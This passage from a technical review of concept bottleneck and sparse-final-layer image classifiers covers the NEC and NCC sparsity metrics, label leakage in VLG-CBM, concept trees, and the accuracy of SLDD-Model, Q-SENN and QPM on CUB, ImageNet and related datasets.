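Srivastava and colleagues also give explanations from the older models at NEC 5. In the label-free model's original explanation of one bird photograph, the largest contribution was 1.77, for "NOT a brown and white color scheme", and all concepts outside the top five together contributed 4.22. At NEC 5, the same concept contributed 2.39 and those outside the top five contributed nothing. The explanation was now complete, but it still consisted mainly of features the bird lacked.

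Across the CUB test images, concepts with negative scores made up only 0.56% of the top-five contributions to VLG-CBM's decisions, compared with 23.10% for the label-free model. Both models have the same kind of final layer, so this improvement probably comes from the concept scores.

### Is NEC fair to dense layers?

LM4CV does worse than the random layer in every comparison, with 3.77% accuracy on ImageNet and 3.63% on CUB at NEC 5. Its final layer is dense, so it can reach NEC 5 only if the whole model has just five concepts. A sparse layer at NEC 5 can use a different five for each class, so a model for CUB's 200 species could use up to 1,000 concepts if its concept layer has that many.

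LM4CV's explanations for three photographs of different birds all use the same five concepts, including "Broad tail that is shorter than other pelican species", and differ only in how much each concept contributes. Even if the concepts are well chosen, five scores carry very little information for distinguishing 200 species.

Srivastava and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a dense layer is an inefficient way to give short explanations because it connects every class to every concept, including irrelevant ones. This is reasonable for someone who wants to understand a single class, since both models present five concepts. It is less reasonable for an auditor who has to check the whole model. The five-concept LM4CV has five concept scores to validate, while a sparse model may have hundreds, and NEC does not account for this difference.

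They also treated the two CLIP-based models differently. LaBo had no method for controlling NEC, so they fitted a sparse layer to its concept scores, and it reached 41.97% on CUB, ten points more than the label-free model with the same backbone. They could have done the same with a larger set of LM4CV's concepts. Without that test, the table cannot separate the quality of LM4CV's concepts from the accuracy lost to its final layer. The comparison with the random layer is particularly hard to interpret, because the random layer did get a sparse final layer.

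NEC also penalizes models whose weights are dense but whose individual decisions depend on few concepts, so De Santis and colleagues prefer to count contributions. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) keeps the metric but relaxes the limit, comparing models at an NEC of about 30, the level the label-free model was designed for. Rankings at 5 and at 30 can differ, so an accuracy is informative only when its NEC is also given.

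### What people preferred

Srivastava and colleagues also ran a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers saw the top five concepts from VLG-CBM and from one other model for the same image and rated which explanation was more reasonable, from 1 (strongly favoring the other model) to 5 (strongly favoring VLG-CBM), with 3 meaning the two were equal. For each comparison, three workers judged each of 200 images.

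VLG-CBM averaged 3.33 against the label-free model and 3.38 against LM4CV, both with a spread of 1.54. With 600 judgments per comparison, the preference is probably not due to chance, but a third of a point is a small margin on this scale. Srivastava and colleagues left LaBo out because its top five concepts usually account for less than 0.01% of the prediction.

The two scores are almost the same, even though the label-free model relies on its top five concepts much more than LM4CV does, according to the pruning test. Like the earlier study of the label-free model, this study measures only how plausible the explanations look.

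## M-CBM and Concept Flow Models: counting concepts per decision

Limiting the number of nonzero weights per class (NEC) also limits how many concepts the whole model can use. At NEC 5, a model can use at most 10 concepts with two classes and 5,000 with 1,000 classes. De Santis and colleagues object that this limit depends on the number of classes and not on how varied the images are. In the extreme case, a yes-or-no task with a single output, the model has only one row of weights and can use only five concepts across all images.

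NEC 5's cap on the number of concepts matters on ISIC 2018, a collection of skin lesion photographs in seven classes, where it allows 35 concepts and M-CBM has 73. It doesn't matter on CUB, where it allows 1,000 and M-CBM has only 278.

### From weights to contributions

De Santis and colleagues propose counting contributions instead of weights. For image $i$, class $r$ and concept $k$, let $u_{k,r}^{(i)} = |s_k^{(i)} W_{rk}|$ be the absolute contribution, and let $u_{(j),r}^{(i)}$ be the $j$-th largest of these. With $n$ images, $C$ classes and $K$ concepts, the number of contributing concepts is

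$$\text{NCC}_\tau = \frac{1}{nC}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{r=1}^{C}\min\left\{\kappa : \sum_{j=1}^{\kappa} u_{(j),r}^{(i)} \ge \tau \sum_{k=1}^{K} u_{k,r}^{(i)}\right\}.$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the share of the total that the counted concepts must cover, and they set it to 0.95. One of their ImageNet explanations, for a photograph that M-CBM correctly classified as "bridegroom", shows how the count works:

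| Concept | Contribution | Share covered so far |
|---|---|---|
| bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet | 4.07 | 41.8% |
| group of people in celebratory or formal attire | 2.06 | 62.9% |
| men's suit jacket with dress shirt and necktie | 1.62 | 79.6% |
| wedding dress bodice and upper skirt | 1.27 | 92.6% |
| standing person in formal or distinctive clothing | 0.46 | 97.3% |
| 2,643 other concepts | 0.26 | 100% |

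Four concepts fall short of 95% and five exceed it, so this image and class add a 5 to the average. With a threshold of 0.9, the count would be 4. (The paper gives only the net sum of the other concepts. If some of them cancel out, their absolute total is larger, but the count stays at 5 as long as that total is below about 0.5.)

With a threshold of 1, NCC equals NEC. Standardized scores are practically never exactly zero, so every nonzero weight makes some contribution to every image. With a lower threshold, NCC can only be smaller, so a layer at NCC 5 usually has more than five weights per class. M-CBM's results show the effect:

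| Dataset | Concepts available | In use at NEC 5 | In use at NCC 5 | Accuracy at NEC 5 | Accuracy at NCC 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2018 | 73 | 29 | 47 | 69.38% | 72.75% |
| CUB | 278 | 253 | 271 | 72.54% | 73.70% |
| ImageNet | 2,648 | 2,343 | 2,572 | 71.23% | 72.18% |

ISIC gains the most, as the objection to NEC would predict. However, its balanced accuracy, which weights the seven classes equally, rises by only 1.2 points, so most of the gain comes from the common classes. Both columns come from the same kind of elastic-net layer, and the higher accuracy at NCC 5 comes from a weaker penalty. NCC changes which model one picks from the regularization path, but the penalty still acts on weights and does not specifically encourage sparse contributions.

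### When NEC and NCC disagree

The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose model A recognizes pineapples with three nonzero weights, and each of the three concepts contributes 1.0 in every photograph. Model B has six weights of 0.5 on concepts that belong to particular settings. For a pineapple in a field, "soil" and "spiky leaves" score 6.0 and 5.6, and the other four concepts score −0.1 each. The absolute contributions are 3.0, 2.8 and four times 0.05, which add up to 6.0. The two largest make up 97% of the total. For a peeled pineapple, two other concepts make up a similar share.

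Model A needs all three of its concepts to reach 95%. If the other classes are similar, model A is sparser by NEC (3 versus 6) and model B is sparser by NCC (2 versus 3).

Model B gets its low NCC from rare concepts. A simplified concept score might have only two values, one for images that show the concept and one for the rest. If 2% of images show it, standardization turns these values into 7.0 and −0.14, so the concept contributes 49 times as much when present as when absent. If half of the images show it, the values are 1 and −1, and the concept contributes equally either way. Real scores are less clear-cut, but a class that depends on common features will have an NCC close to its number of weights.

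NCC also averages over all classes, including those the model did not predict. On ImageNet, 999 of every 1,000 counts are for classes the image does not belong to. A user normally wants to know how many concepts contributed to the predicted class, which could be more or fewer than the average. De Santis and colleagues mention that one can count concepts for the predicted class alone, but their main results average over all classes.

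### How M-CBM gets its concepts

M-CBM takes its concepts from the backbone rather than from a language model's suggestions. It trains a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct the backbone's features from a small number of active units, each of which ideally responds to one thing. GPT-4.1 names each unit based on ten images that activate it and ten that do not, then marks each named concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images. A concept layer learns from these labels, and GLM-SAGA fits a final layer with an elastic-net penalty to the standardized concept scores.

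Rao, Mahajan and colleagues had already built a concept model with a sparse autoencoder in *Discover-then-Name* (2024). Their model, DN-CBM, works only with CLIP because it names each unit after the closest word in CLIP's embedding space. It also uses the units directly as concept scores. De Santis and colleagues treat a unit's name as a guess, so they train new scores to match the name.

GPT-4.1's concept labels are also imperfect. On CUB, they matched the human labels 69.46% of the time when the model saw 25 images in one grid, and 74.00% when it saw them one at a time. Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the human labels. M-CBM uses the grids because labelling single images would have raised the cost for ImageNet from about $370 to $9,250.

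### Labels that give away the class

VLG-CBM was the strongest earlier model at NEC 5, but De Santis and colleagues did not include its original version in their accuracy comparison. In that version, the detector searches each image only for the concepts listed for the image's true class and labels all others 0 without checking. If "a red head" is listed for one woodpecker but not for another red-headed species, photographs of the other species are labeled as having no red head. The concept layer then learns to recognize the woodpecker instead of red heads in general.

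To test how much this matters, they replaced all of VLG-CBM's concept names on CUB with random words preceded by "bird", such as "bird pizza", and left the rest of the method unchanged. The model came close to the standard network's accuracy at an NCC of about 1.5 with both random and real names, so one or two meaningless concepts were enough to identify a species.

A likely reason is that the detector finds a "bird pizza" in many pictures of birds. When it searches only photographs of one species, the label is nearly the same as the species label. When De Santis and colleagues had the detector search every image for every concept, accuracy dropped substantially with both real and random names, and it also fell as the layer became sparser, which it had hardly done before. Real names now gave slightly higher accuracy than random ones at low NCC.

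In VLG-CBM's earlier results, accuracy on CUB barely fell at NEC 5. This is weaker evidence of good concepts than it seemed, because leaked class labels would produce the same pattern.

Srivastava and colleagues used a random concept layer as a control, but it could not reveal this problem because its weights are never trained on the leaky labels. Using random concept names tests the labelling itself, because the concept layer trains normally on labels for meaningless concepts. The evidence covers only CUB, so it's unclear how much the labels leak on ImageNet, where many classes differ more from each other than bird species do.

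M-CBM only partly passes the random-name test. Its real concepts give higher accuracy than random names at NCC 3 to 5, but the accuracies are similar from about NCC 10 upwards. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that leakage remains and that random names still give much higher accuracy than expected.

### Accuracy at equal NCC

The comparison uses a version of VLG-CBM that searches every image for every concept. Each table cell gives accuracy at NCC 5, then average accuracy over the same six levels as ANEC-avg (5 to 30), both in percent. The standard network has no bottleneck, so it has one figure per dataset.

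| Model | CUB | ISIC | ISIC, balanced | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 76.67 | 79.37 | 75.37 | 76.15 |
| Label-free | 58.08 / 71.09 | 61.44 / 67.55 | 64.29 / 67.30 | 62.20 / 69.08 |
| DN-CBM, CLIP ResNet-50 | 38.21 / 48.98 | 35.38 / 54.61 | 39.85 / 52.85 | 46.71 / 57.24 |
| DN-CBM, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.12 / 66.19 | 43.92 / 56.08 | 42.47 / 53.56 | 60.23 / 69.98 |
| VLG-CBM, all images searched | 69.12 / 72.25 | 64.55 / 72.61 | 64.63 / 70.80 | – |
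| M-CBM | 73.70 / 74.18 | 72.75 / 75.51 | 70.14 / 71.54 | 72.18 / 73.64 |

At NCC 5, M-CBM is 3.0 points below the standard network on CUB, 6.6 on ISIC and 4.0 on ImageNet. These gaps combine the accuracy lost to the bottleneck with the accuracy lost to sparsity, and we can't separate the two without a dense layer on M-CBM's scores. M-CBM loses less accuracy to sparsity than the label-free model does. Its accuracy at NCC 5 is 0.5 points below its six-level average on CUB and 1.5 below on ImageNet, compared with 13.0 and 6.9 for the label-free model.

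The six-level average on CUB is a poor test of whether the concepts are meaningful, because five of the six levels are at NCC 10 or above, where random names do about as well. The result at NCC 5 is more informative. DN-CBM's low accuracy on CUB and ISIC may be due more to its backbone than to its concepts, since it has to use CLIP while the other models use networks trained on each dataset.

M-CBM ranks first only if the original VLG-CBM is excluded. At NEC 5 and with similar backbones, M-CBM is 3.25 points less accurate than the original VLG-CBM on CUB and 1.92 points less accurate on ImageNet. The random-name test gives good reason to discount VLG-CBM's lead on CUB. Nobody has run that test on ImageNet, and searching every image for every concept would take about 300 GPU-days, so we don't know which model has the better concepts on that dataset.

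M-CBM's accuracy also depends heavily on the annotator. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with the open model InternVL3.5, and the embedding model with an open one, ImageNet accuracy at NCC 5 fell from 72.18% to 56.76%, below the label-free model. The six-level average fell much less, from 73.64% to 68.76%. A layer that can combine many concepts can partly make up for poor labels, while a very sparse layer is less able to. InternVL3.5 gave many units similar, generic names, and merging the duplicates left 1,768 concepts instead of 2,648. On CUB, accuracy at NCC 5 dropped by only 2.3 points.

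### A tree of small bottlenecks

In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) limit the concepts behind a decision by splitting classification into steps. They average the CLIP embeddings of each class's images, cluster the averages into a tree, and give every branching point its own short list of concepts. To classify a cat, the model might first choose between animals and vehicles, then pick out domesticated animals, and finally separate cats from dogs and horses.

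Each branching point, or internal node, is a small concept bottleneck model. It multiplies its concept scores by its own weights and converts the results into a probability for each branch. The probability of a class is the product of the branch probabilities along its path and a learned correction for that class. For one misclassified photograph, the model assigned 100% to "Objects & Structures", then 69.24% to "Everyday Objects & Apparel", then 99.21% to "reel". The product of these probabilities is 68.69%, and most of the uncertainty comes from the second step.

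In a flat model, which has one final layer for all classes, the concept "vehicle body paint" can add to the probability of a cat. Wang and Paschke show this happening for a photograph of a cat. It can't happen if the concept belongs to a node that only separates vehicles.

They argue that the tree also makes it harder to classify images with random concepts. Their Proposition 4.1 assumes that a linear classifier can separate the classes using the $d$ numbers in an image's embedding. Let $R$ be the total number of random concepts and $m$ the number of internal nodes. To keep the classes separable, one needs

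$$R = \Omega(d) \ \text{in a flat model}, \qquad R = \Omega(md) \ \text{in a tree},$$

where $\Omega(d)$ means at least some constant times $d$. For the flat model, the reasoning is the same as in the random-layer theorem. In a tree, a node can't use the scores of other nodes, so each one needs its own set of about $d$. If the constant is 1, CLIP's 512-number embedding takes 512 random concepts in a flat model and 2,048 in a tree with four nodes.

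Wang and Paschke explain the proposition but don't prove it, and the claim that every node needs on the order of $d$ concepts looks too strong. If two groups of images lie far apart, a few random directions may separate them. Their experiments on CIFAR-10, with four internal nodes, suggest that the requirement is lower in practice:

| Random concepts in total | Flat model | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63.46% | 30.11% |
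| 32 | 84.01% | 60.76% |
| 64 | 89.78% | 75.95% |
| 128 | 91.26% | 86.30% |
| 512 | 92.63% | 90.39% |

The flat model reaches nearly 90% accuracy with 64 random concepts, an eighth of the embedding's size. The predicted factor of $m$ holds up better. With 64 random concepts at each of its four nodes, or 256 in total, the tree reaches 88.94%, about the same as a flat model with 64. Accuracy with 60 random concepts falls as nodes are added, from 88.41% with one internal node to 71.86% with four and 54.05% with nine. But a four-node tree with 512 random concepts is still about 90% accurate, so the tree raises the number of concepts needed for this kind of leakage but doesn't prevent it.

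### The elastic net with random concepts

An elastic-net penalty also limits what a model can do with random concepts. Wang and Paschke compared the penalty's effect on flat models and trees on CIFAR-10, with $\alpha = 0.9$ and 20 penalty strengths from 0.01 to 20. They divided the penalty by the number of weights, as in the post-hoc model, and measured sparsity as the share of weights with absolute values below 0.01.

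With 1,000 random concepts in the flat model and 1,000 at each of the tree's four nodes, both models lost accuracy similarly as sparsity increased. When the flat model had 4,000 concepts, matching the tree's total, the tree lost accuracy earlier and more sharply. This fits the proposition, since each node had only 1,000 random scores available while the flat model had all 4,000.

The paper plots these results without listing the values, but it gives accuracy figures for a flat model with 60 random concepts: 84.53% at λ = 0.1, 70.02% at λ = 0.5 and 37.29% at λ = 0.8. Without a penalty, such a model had reached 89.20%. The results around λ = 0.6 were unstable, with a standard deviation of 13 points over three runs.

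A flat model with real concepts loses far less accuracy. In another experiment, the post-hoc model's accuracy fell from 91.36% without a penalty to 85.85% at λ = 0.8, where its NEC was 5. At the same λ, it was almost 49 points more accurate than the model with random concepts. The comparison is rough, because the post-hoc model used $\alpha = 0.99$ and we don't know how many weights the random-concept model had left.

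Still, the gap is large enough to weaken the case that a tree is needed to limit leakage. Wang and Paschke measure the benefit of real concepts as the relative gain over random ones. On CIFAR-10, without a penalty, the tree gains 19.8%, while LaBo, a flat model, gains 1.9%. By the same formula, the flat model at λ = 0.8 gains about 130%. The tree's clearer advantage is that it keeps more accuracy with real concepts.

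### Real concepts in a tree

Without a sparsity penalty, the tree is about as accurate as LaBo with the same total number of concepts. Each NEC cell in the table gives LaBo's value first, then the tree's.

| Dataset | Flat, random | LaBo | Tree, random | Tree, real concepts | NEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.20% | 90.93% | 76.46% | 91.59% | 58 / 7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.50% | 70.98% | 62.00% | 72.29% | 184 / 55 |
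| CUB | 52.23% | 65.13% | 47.08% | 65.68% | 358 / 109 |
| ImageNet | 72.82% | 72.86% | 69.61% | 72.88% | 868 / 339 |

On ImageNet, real concepts improve the tree by only 3.3 points over random ones. With 339 concepts per class, the tree's explanations are also far from readable.

Wang and Paschke tested shorter explanations on CIFAR-10 by adding a sparsity penalty to the tree. At NEC 5, the tree reached 90.66% accuracy and the post-hoc model 85.85%. At NEC 3, they reached 90.61% and 84.41%. Reducing the tree to three concepts per class lowered its accuracy by only about one point.

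The tree's NEC values on CIFAR-10 are puzzling, though. The tree had 60 concepts in total, and every internal node leads to at least two of the ten classes. Each concept should therefore count towards at least two classes, for an average of at least 12 per class, not 7, unless many weights are close to zero or the tree had fewer concepts than stated. The paper does not explain how it counts NEC in a tree. If the method differs from the one for flat models, the comparisons at NEC 5 and 3 are not at equal sparsity.

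### What a count per decision misses

At a threshold of 0.95, the uncounted concepts can supply up to 5% of the absolute total. In the bridegroom example, that is almost 0.5 points of class score. If another class were only 0.3 points behind, the uncounted concepts could determine the prediction, and the five counted ones would not explain why one class won. Such small margins are especially likely between similar bird species. One could measure how often this happens by deleting the uncounted contributions for each image and checking how many predictions change, but De Santis and colleagues do not report such a test.

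A low count may also mean that the concepts contributed little to the prediction. For one photograph of a melanoma, DN-CBM's explanation consisted of "magnesium" with a contribution of 0.05 and "ted" with 0.03, while all other concepts together rounded to zero. The prediction was correct, but its confidence was only 17%, compared with 14% for an even guess among seven classes. NCC leaves out the bias and ignores the absolute size of the contributions, so an explanation like this can look good because it is short.

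NCC also doesn't measure whether the counted concepts are really in the image. *Clarity* (2026) therefore combines sparsity per image with accuracy and the precision of the predicted concepts. An earlier measure, the average number of active concepts per image in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024), has the same limitation as NCC.

Finally, the five concepts behind a decision can differ from image to image. M-CBM uses 2,572 concepts on ImageNet at NCC 5, and it may classify two pineapple photographs using entirely different sets of five. A layer with five weights per class gives each class one short list that applies to all images, so a person can check or edit it once. Models that learn a separate mask for each image, such as Concept Discovery Models, lack such a list, like M-CBM. A tree has a fixed list for each class, but on CUB that list averages 109 concepts.

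## SLDD-Model and QPM: retraining the features for five weights per class

Most of the sparse models described so far fit the final layer last, on scores or features that no longer change. If no five of these are enough to recognize a class, the final layer loses accuracy, and the layers below cannot adapt. In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) instead choose a sparse final layer, fix it, and then retrain the rest of the network to suit it.

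The SLDD-Model ("sparse low-dimensional decision") uses 50 features in total and about five per class, because people can follow only about seven things at once. The network learns these features itself and they have no names, so this is not a concept bottleneck model. But it shows how much accuracy a sparse layer loses because its inputs are frozen.

### From 2,048 features to 50

Training has four stages. The first trains the whole network with a dense final layer and adds a diversity loss to the usual classification loss. The network computes each feature at every position of a coarse grid over the image and then averages over the positions. Write $m_{jp}$ for the value of feature $j$ at position $p$, $z_j$ for its average, and $c$ for the predicted class. Then

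$$a_{jp} = \frac{\exp(m_{jp})}{\sum_{p'}\exp(m_{jp'})}\cdot\frac{z_j}{\max_k z_k}\cdot\frac{|W_{cj}|}{\sqrt{\sum_k W_{ck}^2}}, \qquad L_{\text{div}} = -\sum_p \max_j a_{jp}.$$

The first factor describes where in the image the feature is active, as shares that add up to 1. The other two give more weight to features that are strongly active and matter for the predicted class. Suppose two features are equally important, and the product of these two factors is 0.71 for each. If both features are concentrated on the bird's beak, the sum over positions is 0.71. If one is concentrated on the beak and the other on the tail, the sum is 1.41 and the loss is lower. Training therefore pushes features towards different parts of the image. This matters for a sparse layer because each class has only five features, and if two of them respond to the same thing, one is redundant.

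The second stage selects 50 of the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50. It uses a version of GLM-SAGA that treats all the weights of one feature, the column $w_j$ of $W$, as a group. With $T$ as the set of features selected so far, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ as in ordinary GLM-SAGA, the proximal step becomes

$$\operatorname{prox}(w_j) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\|w_j\|_2-\lambda_1}{(1+\lambda_2)\,\|w_j\|_2}\;w_j & \text{if } \|w_j\|_2 > \lambda_1 \text{ and } \left(j \in T \text{ or } \|w_j\|_2 = \max_{k \notin T}\|w_k\|_2\right) \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

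Among the features outside $T$, only the one with the longest column can keep its weights. When a solution on the path uses a new feature, that feature joins $T$ and the solver restarts. This repeats until $T$ has 50 features. As printed in the paper, without the inner brackets, the condition would flip the signs of a selected feature's weights whenever its column was shorter than $\lambda_1$.

The third stage fits an ordinary GLM-SAGA path on the 50 features and selects a layer from it with at most five nonzero weights per class on average. The fourth stage freezes this layer and retrains everything below it.

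### Accuracy on frozen and retrained features

Norrenbrock and colleagues tested the SLDD-Model on CUB, NABirds (a larger set with 555 bird classes), datasets of aircraft and car models, and ImageNet. They also tested a version that skips feature selection and can use all 2,048 features. Every sparse layer in the table averages at most five weights per class.

| Dataset | Dense | 2,048 features, frozen | 2,048 features, retrained | 50 features, frozen | 50 features, retrained |
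|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 86.6% | 84.0% | 86.5% | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| NABirds | 84.4% | 81.0% | 84.0% | 79.8% | 81.7% |
| Aircraft | 91.4% | 90.7% | 91.1% | 89.8% | 90.1% |
| Stanford Cars | 93.6% | 92.1% | 93.3% | 91.1% | 92.0% |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 62.2% | 76.7% | 44.8% | 72.8% |

With all features available, a sparse layer on frozen features lowers accuracy by between 0.7 points (aircraft) and 13.9 points (ImageNet). After retraining, the sparse model is at most 0.4 points below the dense one, and on ImageNet it is slightly better. With 50 features, the retrained model is still 1.3 to 3.3 points below the dense one, but on ImageNet retraining recovers 28 of the 31 points lost.

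Features that suit the sparse layer better account for only part of this recovery. On ImageNet, the sparse model may have beaten the dense one because it trained for longer, while the dense model was a pretrained network used unchanged. L1 shrinkage probably also causes some of the frozen layers' accuracy loss, since those layers come straight from a strongly penalized part of the regularization path.

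The near-perfect recovery with 2,048 features has another drawback. With so many features to choose from, retraining can turn some of them into detectors for a single class. The explanation for classifying an image as a jay would then be little more than that the jay feature is active. *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) gives an extreme example with two pretrained versions of ResNet-50. On the features of one version, GLM-SAGA reaches 58% accuracy on ImageNet with 4.7 features per class. On the other, it reaches 66% with only 1.1, because those features already detect classes. A very low number of weights per class can therefore indicate that the explanations are uninformative.

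Limiting the model to 50 features keeps each feature from simply detecting one class. With five weights per class, each feature contributes to an average of 20 classes on CUB and 100 on ImageNet.

### Which step recovers the accuracy

The next table separates the effects of the diversity loss and of retraining, for models with 50 features:

| Dataset | Neither | Diversity loss only | Retraining only | Both |
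|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 79.5% | 81.7% | 83.4% | 84.0% |
| NABirds | 77.3% | 79.8% | 80.7% | 81.7% |
| Aircraft | 87.3% | 89.8% | 88.1% | 90.1% |
| Stanford Cars | 89.3% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 92.0% |

Retraining helps more than the diversity loss on the two bird datasets, and the two help equally on cars. On aircraft, the diversity loss produces most of the gain, although it also made the dense model 1.4 points more accurate. The gains overlap. On CUB, the diversity loss alone adds 2.2 points and retraining alone adds 3.9, but together they add only 4.5. On ImageNet, Norrenbrock and colleagues started from the pretrained network and skipped the first stage, so the entire rise from 44.8% to 72.8% happened during retraining.

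With a different backbone, DenseNet121, retraining lowered accuracy on NABirds from 72.8% to 64.6% when all features were available, but raised it from 71.0% to 80.5% with 50 features. Norrenbrock and colleagues observed some instability with this backbone and take the difference as a sign that sharing features among classes helps.

### Q-SENN: three possible weights

The SLDD-Model's weights can differ in size, so a feature can have a large weight for one gull species and a small one for another. Higher activation of that feature then favours the first species over the second. Q-SENN prevents this by allowing only three weight values, $-\alpha$, 0 and $\alpha$.

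Q-SENN starts from the layer with the weakest penalty on the GLM-SAGA path and keeps the largest weights, five per class on average. It then gives them all the same size, $\alpha$, the average of their absolute values, but keeps their signs. For example, weights of 0.9, −0.5 and 0.4 become 0.6, −0.6 and 0.6. The penalty now serves mainly to rank the weights, and the cutoff sets their number. After retraining the features, Q-SENN fits and quantizes the layer again. It repeats this cycle several times so that it can drop connections that no longer help.

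Quantization did not reduce accuracy on ordinary images. On CUB, Norrenbrock and colleagues measured 85.9% with it and 85.4% without. It also spread decisions more evenly across features, with the most important feature accounting for 30% of a decision on average, compared with 47% without it.

TravelingBirds is a version of CUB in which each species has a typical background in the training images but not in the test images. The dense network reached 39.4% accuracy on it and a sparse layer on its frozen features 36.0%, while the SLDD-Model reached 64.1% and Q-SENN 67.3%. Combining sparsity with retraining largely stopped the model from relying on backgrounds, which sparsity alone did not do. The diversity loss may have contributed, since the dense network in this comparison trained without it. Q-SENN's accuracy was 63.9% without repeating the cycle and 70.0% without quantization.

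### QPM: exactly five features per class

Q-SENN and the SLDD-Model have five weights per class only on average. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) gives every class exactly five features, each with a weight of 1, and removes the biases, so a class's score is the sum of its five feature values.

QPM needs no L1 penalty because it chooses the features by solving a quadratic program, an optimization problem whose objective multiplies pairs of variables. Let $q_j$ be 1 if the model keeps feature $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $W_{cj}$ be 1 if class $c$ uses it and 0 otherwise. The program maximizes

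$$\sum_{c,j} A_{cj}\,W_{cj}\,q_j \;-\; \sum_{j,k} R_{jk}\,q_j\,q_k \;+\; \sum_j b_j\,q_j$$

subject to

$$\sum_j q_j = 50, \qquad \sum_j W_{cj}\,q_j = 5 \ \text{ for every class } c, \qquad \sum_j W_{cj}W_{c'j}\,q_j < 5 \ \text{ for all } c \ne c'.$$

$A_{cj}$ is the correlation between feature $j$ and membership of class $c$ over the training images. $R_{jk}$ is high when two features correlate with the same classes, so the second term discourages duplicates. $b_j$ favours features that are active in a small part of the image. The last constraint prevents two classes from having the same five features. There are about 2.1 million ways to choose five features out of 50, so even the 1,000 classes of ImageNet can each have a different set.

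The program is much easier than finding the most accurate layer with five weights per class, because it adds up correlations computed in advance instead of fitting a classifier. If the 50 features were known and duplicates were allowed, each class would get the five features that correlate with it most. The hard part is choosing 50 features that work for all the classes together.

Norrenbrock and colleagues first solve the problem while limiting only the total number of connections. They then add constraints for classes that got too few features or the same set as another class, and solve it again. This usually takes less than four hours for CUB and cars and about 11 hours for ImageNet. The solution's objective value is within 1% of the best possible, but the objective measures correlation, not accuracy. Retraining then adapts the features to their assigned classes.

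The penalty on similar features raises accuracy more than the other secondary term does. On CUB, QPM reached 84.6% with the correlation term alone, 85.0% with the similarity penalty added, and 85.1% with all three terms.

The model's explanations can directly show how it distinguishes similar classes. In one QPM, Rottweilers and Dobermans share four features and differ only in one that responds to the head. The model classified a Doberman as a Rottweiler in a photograph where its head was not visible, an error that someone could have predicted by comparing the two classes' features.

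### Accuracy of the successors

*CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) requires more pairs of similar classes to share four of their five features. It also sets negative activations to zero and adds a second loss during retraining. The table compares the models, all with a ResNet-50 and images of 224 by 224 pixels. The CUB images are cropped to the bird, so these accuracies are not comparable with those of the concept models in earlier sections.

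| Model | Features in total | Weights per class | CUB | Stanford Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2,048 | 2,048 | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% |
| GLM-SAGA, frozen features | 807 to 1,627 | 5 on average | 78.0% | 86.8% | 58.0% |
| SLDD-Model | 50 | 5 on average | 84.5% | 91.1% | 72.7% |
| Q-SENN | 50 | 5 on average | 84.7% | 91.5% | 74.3% |
| QPM | 50 | exactly 5 | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% |
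| CHiQPM | 50 | exactly 5 | 85.3% | 91.9% | 75.3% |

On frozen features, using five weights per class lowers accuracy by 8.6 points on CUB, 5.3 on cars and 18.1 on ImageNet. CHiQPM is only 1.3, 0.2 and 0.8 points below the dense network, although it uses far fewer features. The baseline is somewhat uncertain because *Take 5* gives two accuracies for a sparse layer on an ordinary network's frozen features, 78.0% and 81.8% on CUB, and 58.0% and 62.2% on ImageNet. Even with the higher figures, retraining removes most of the accuracy loss.

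Retraining the features improves accuracy far more than changing the method for choosing the weights. On CUB, moving from frozen features to the SLDD-Model adds 6.5 points, and moving from the SLDD-Model to QPM adds another 0.6. The quadratic program helps more in smaller models, adding 1.5 points at 20 features.

Retraining the backbone may not even be necessary. In *DINO-QPM*, Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2026) leave DINOv2, a large pretrained network, unchanged and train a small network between it and a QPM layer. They report higher accuracy than a linear classifier on DINOv2's own features. That comparison does not isolate the effect of sparsity, because the small network is nonlinear and can compute things that the linear classifier cannot. But it suggests that adapting only the part just below the final layer can be enough, and in a concept bottleneck model that part is the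 concept layer.

### What the features stand for

These features have no names in advance. After training, someone has to work out what each one responds to, which may not be a single concept.

For Q-SENN, Norrenbrock and colleagues used CLIP to name features after CUB's attributes. They converted each attribute into a phrase, such as "a photo of a red wing of a bird", and chose the phrase whose similarity to the training images rose and fell most closely with the feature. To check the names, they used human labels to rank all 312 attributes for each feature. The name chosen by CLIP ranked 43rd on average, compared with about 157th for a random choice. Among attributes of the same type, such as wing colours, its average rank was between second and third. The names are therefore often roughly right, but they are not reliable labels.

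Many QPM features respond to several unrelated things. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) took the training images that activate each feature and grouped them by which units were active in earlier layers. It found an average of 2.6 groups per feature on CUB and 4.9 on ImageNet. One feature responded to both white seabirds and sparrows. The numbers depend on the method, and grouping the images with another network's features gave an average of 4.2 on CUB.

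A test with a known answer supports the finding. Norrenbrock and colleagues trained QPMs on birds and cars together, and some features were used for both bird and car classes. Their method split all of these features into groups that contained only birds or only cars, without being told which classes were birds and which were cars.

Retraining encourages features that mix several properties. If a feature serves 100 classes, training pushes it to be active on images of any of them, but 100 ImageNet classes are unlikely to share one visible property. The feature can instead respond to a few different properties that together cover the classes. A list of five features may therefore be hard to interpret, because each feature can stand for several properties.

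### Would named concepts keep their meaning?

None of these papers retrains a named concept layer, but the same procedure could be applied to one: fit a sparse final layer, fix it, and continue training the concept layer on the class labels. The mathematics suggests that the scores would drift away from their names. For one image, the slope of the classification loss with respect to concept score $s_j$ is

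$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = \sum_c (p_c - y_c)\,W_{cj},$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$, and $y_c$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Nothing in this formula depends on whether the concept is in the image.

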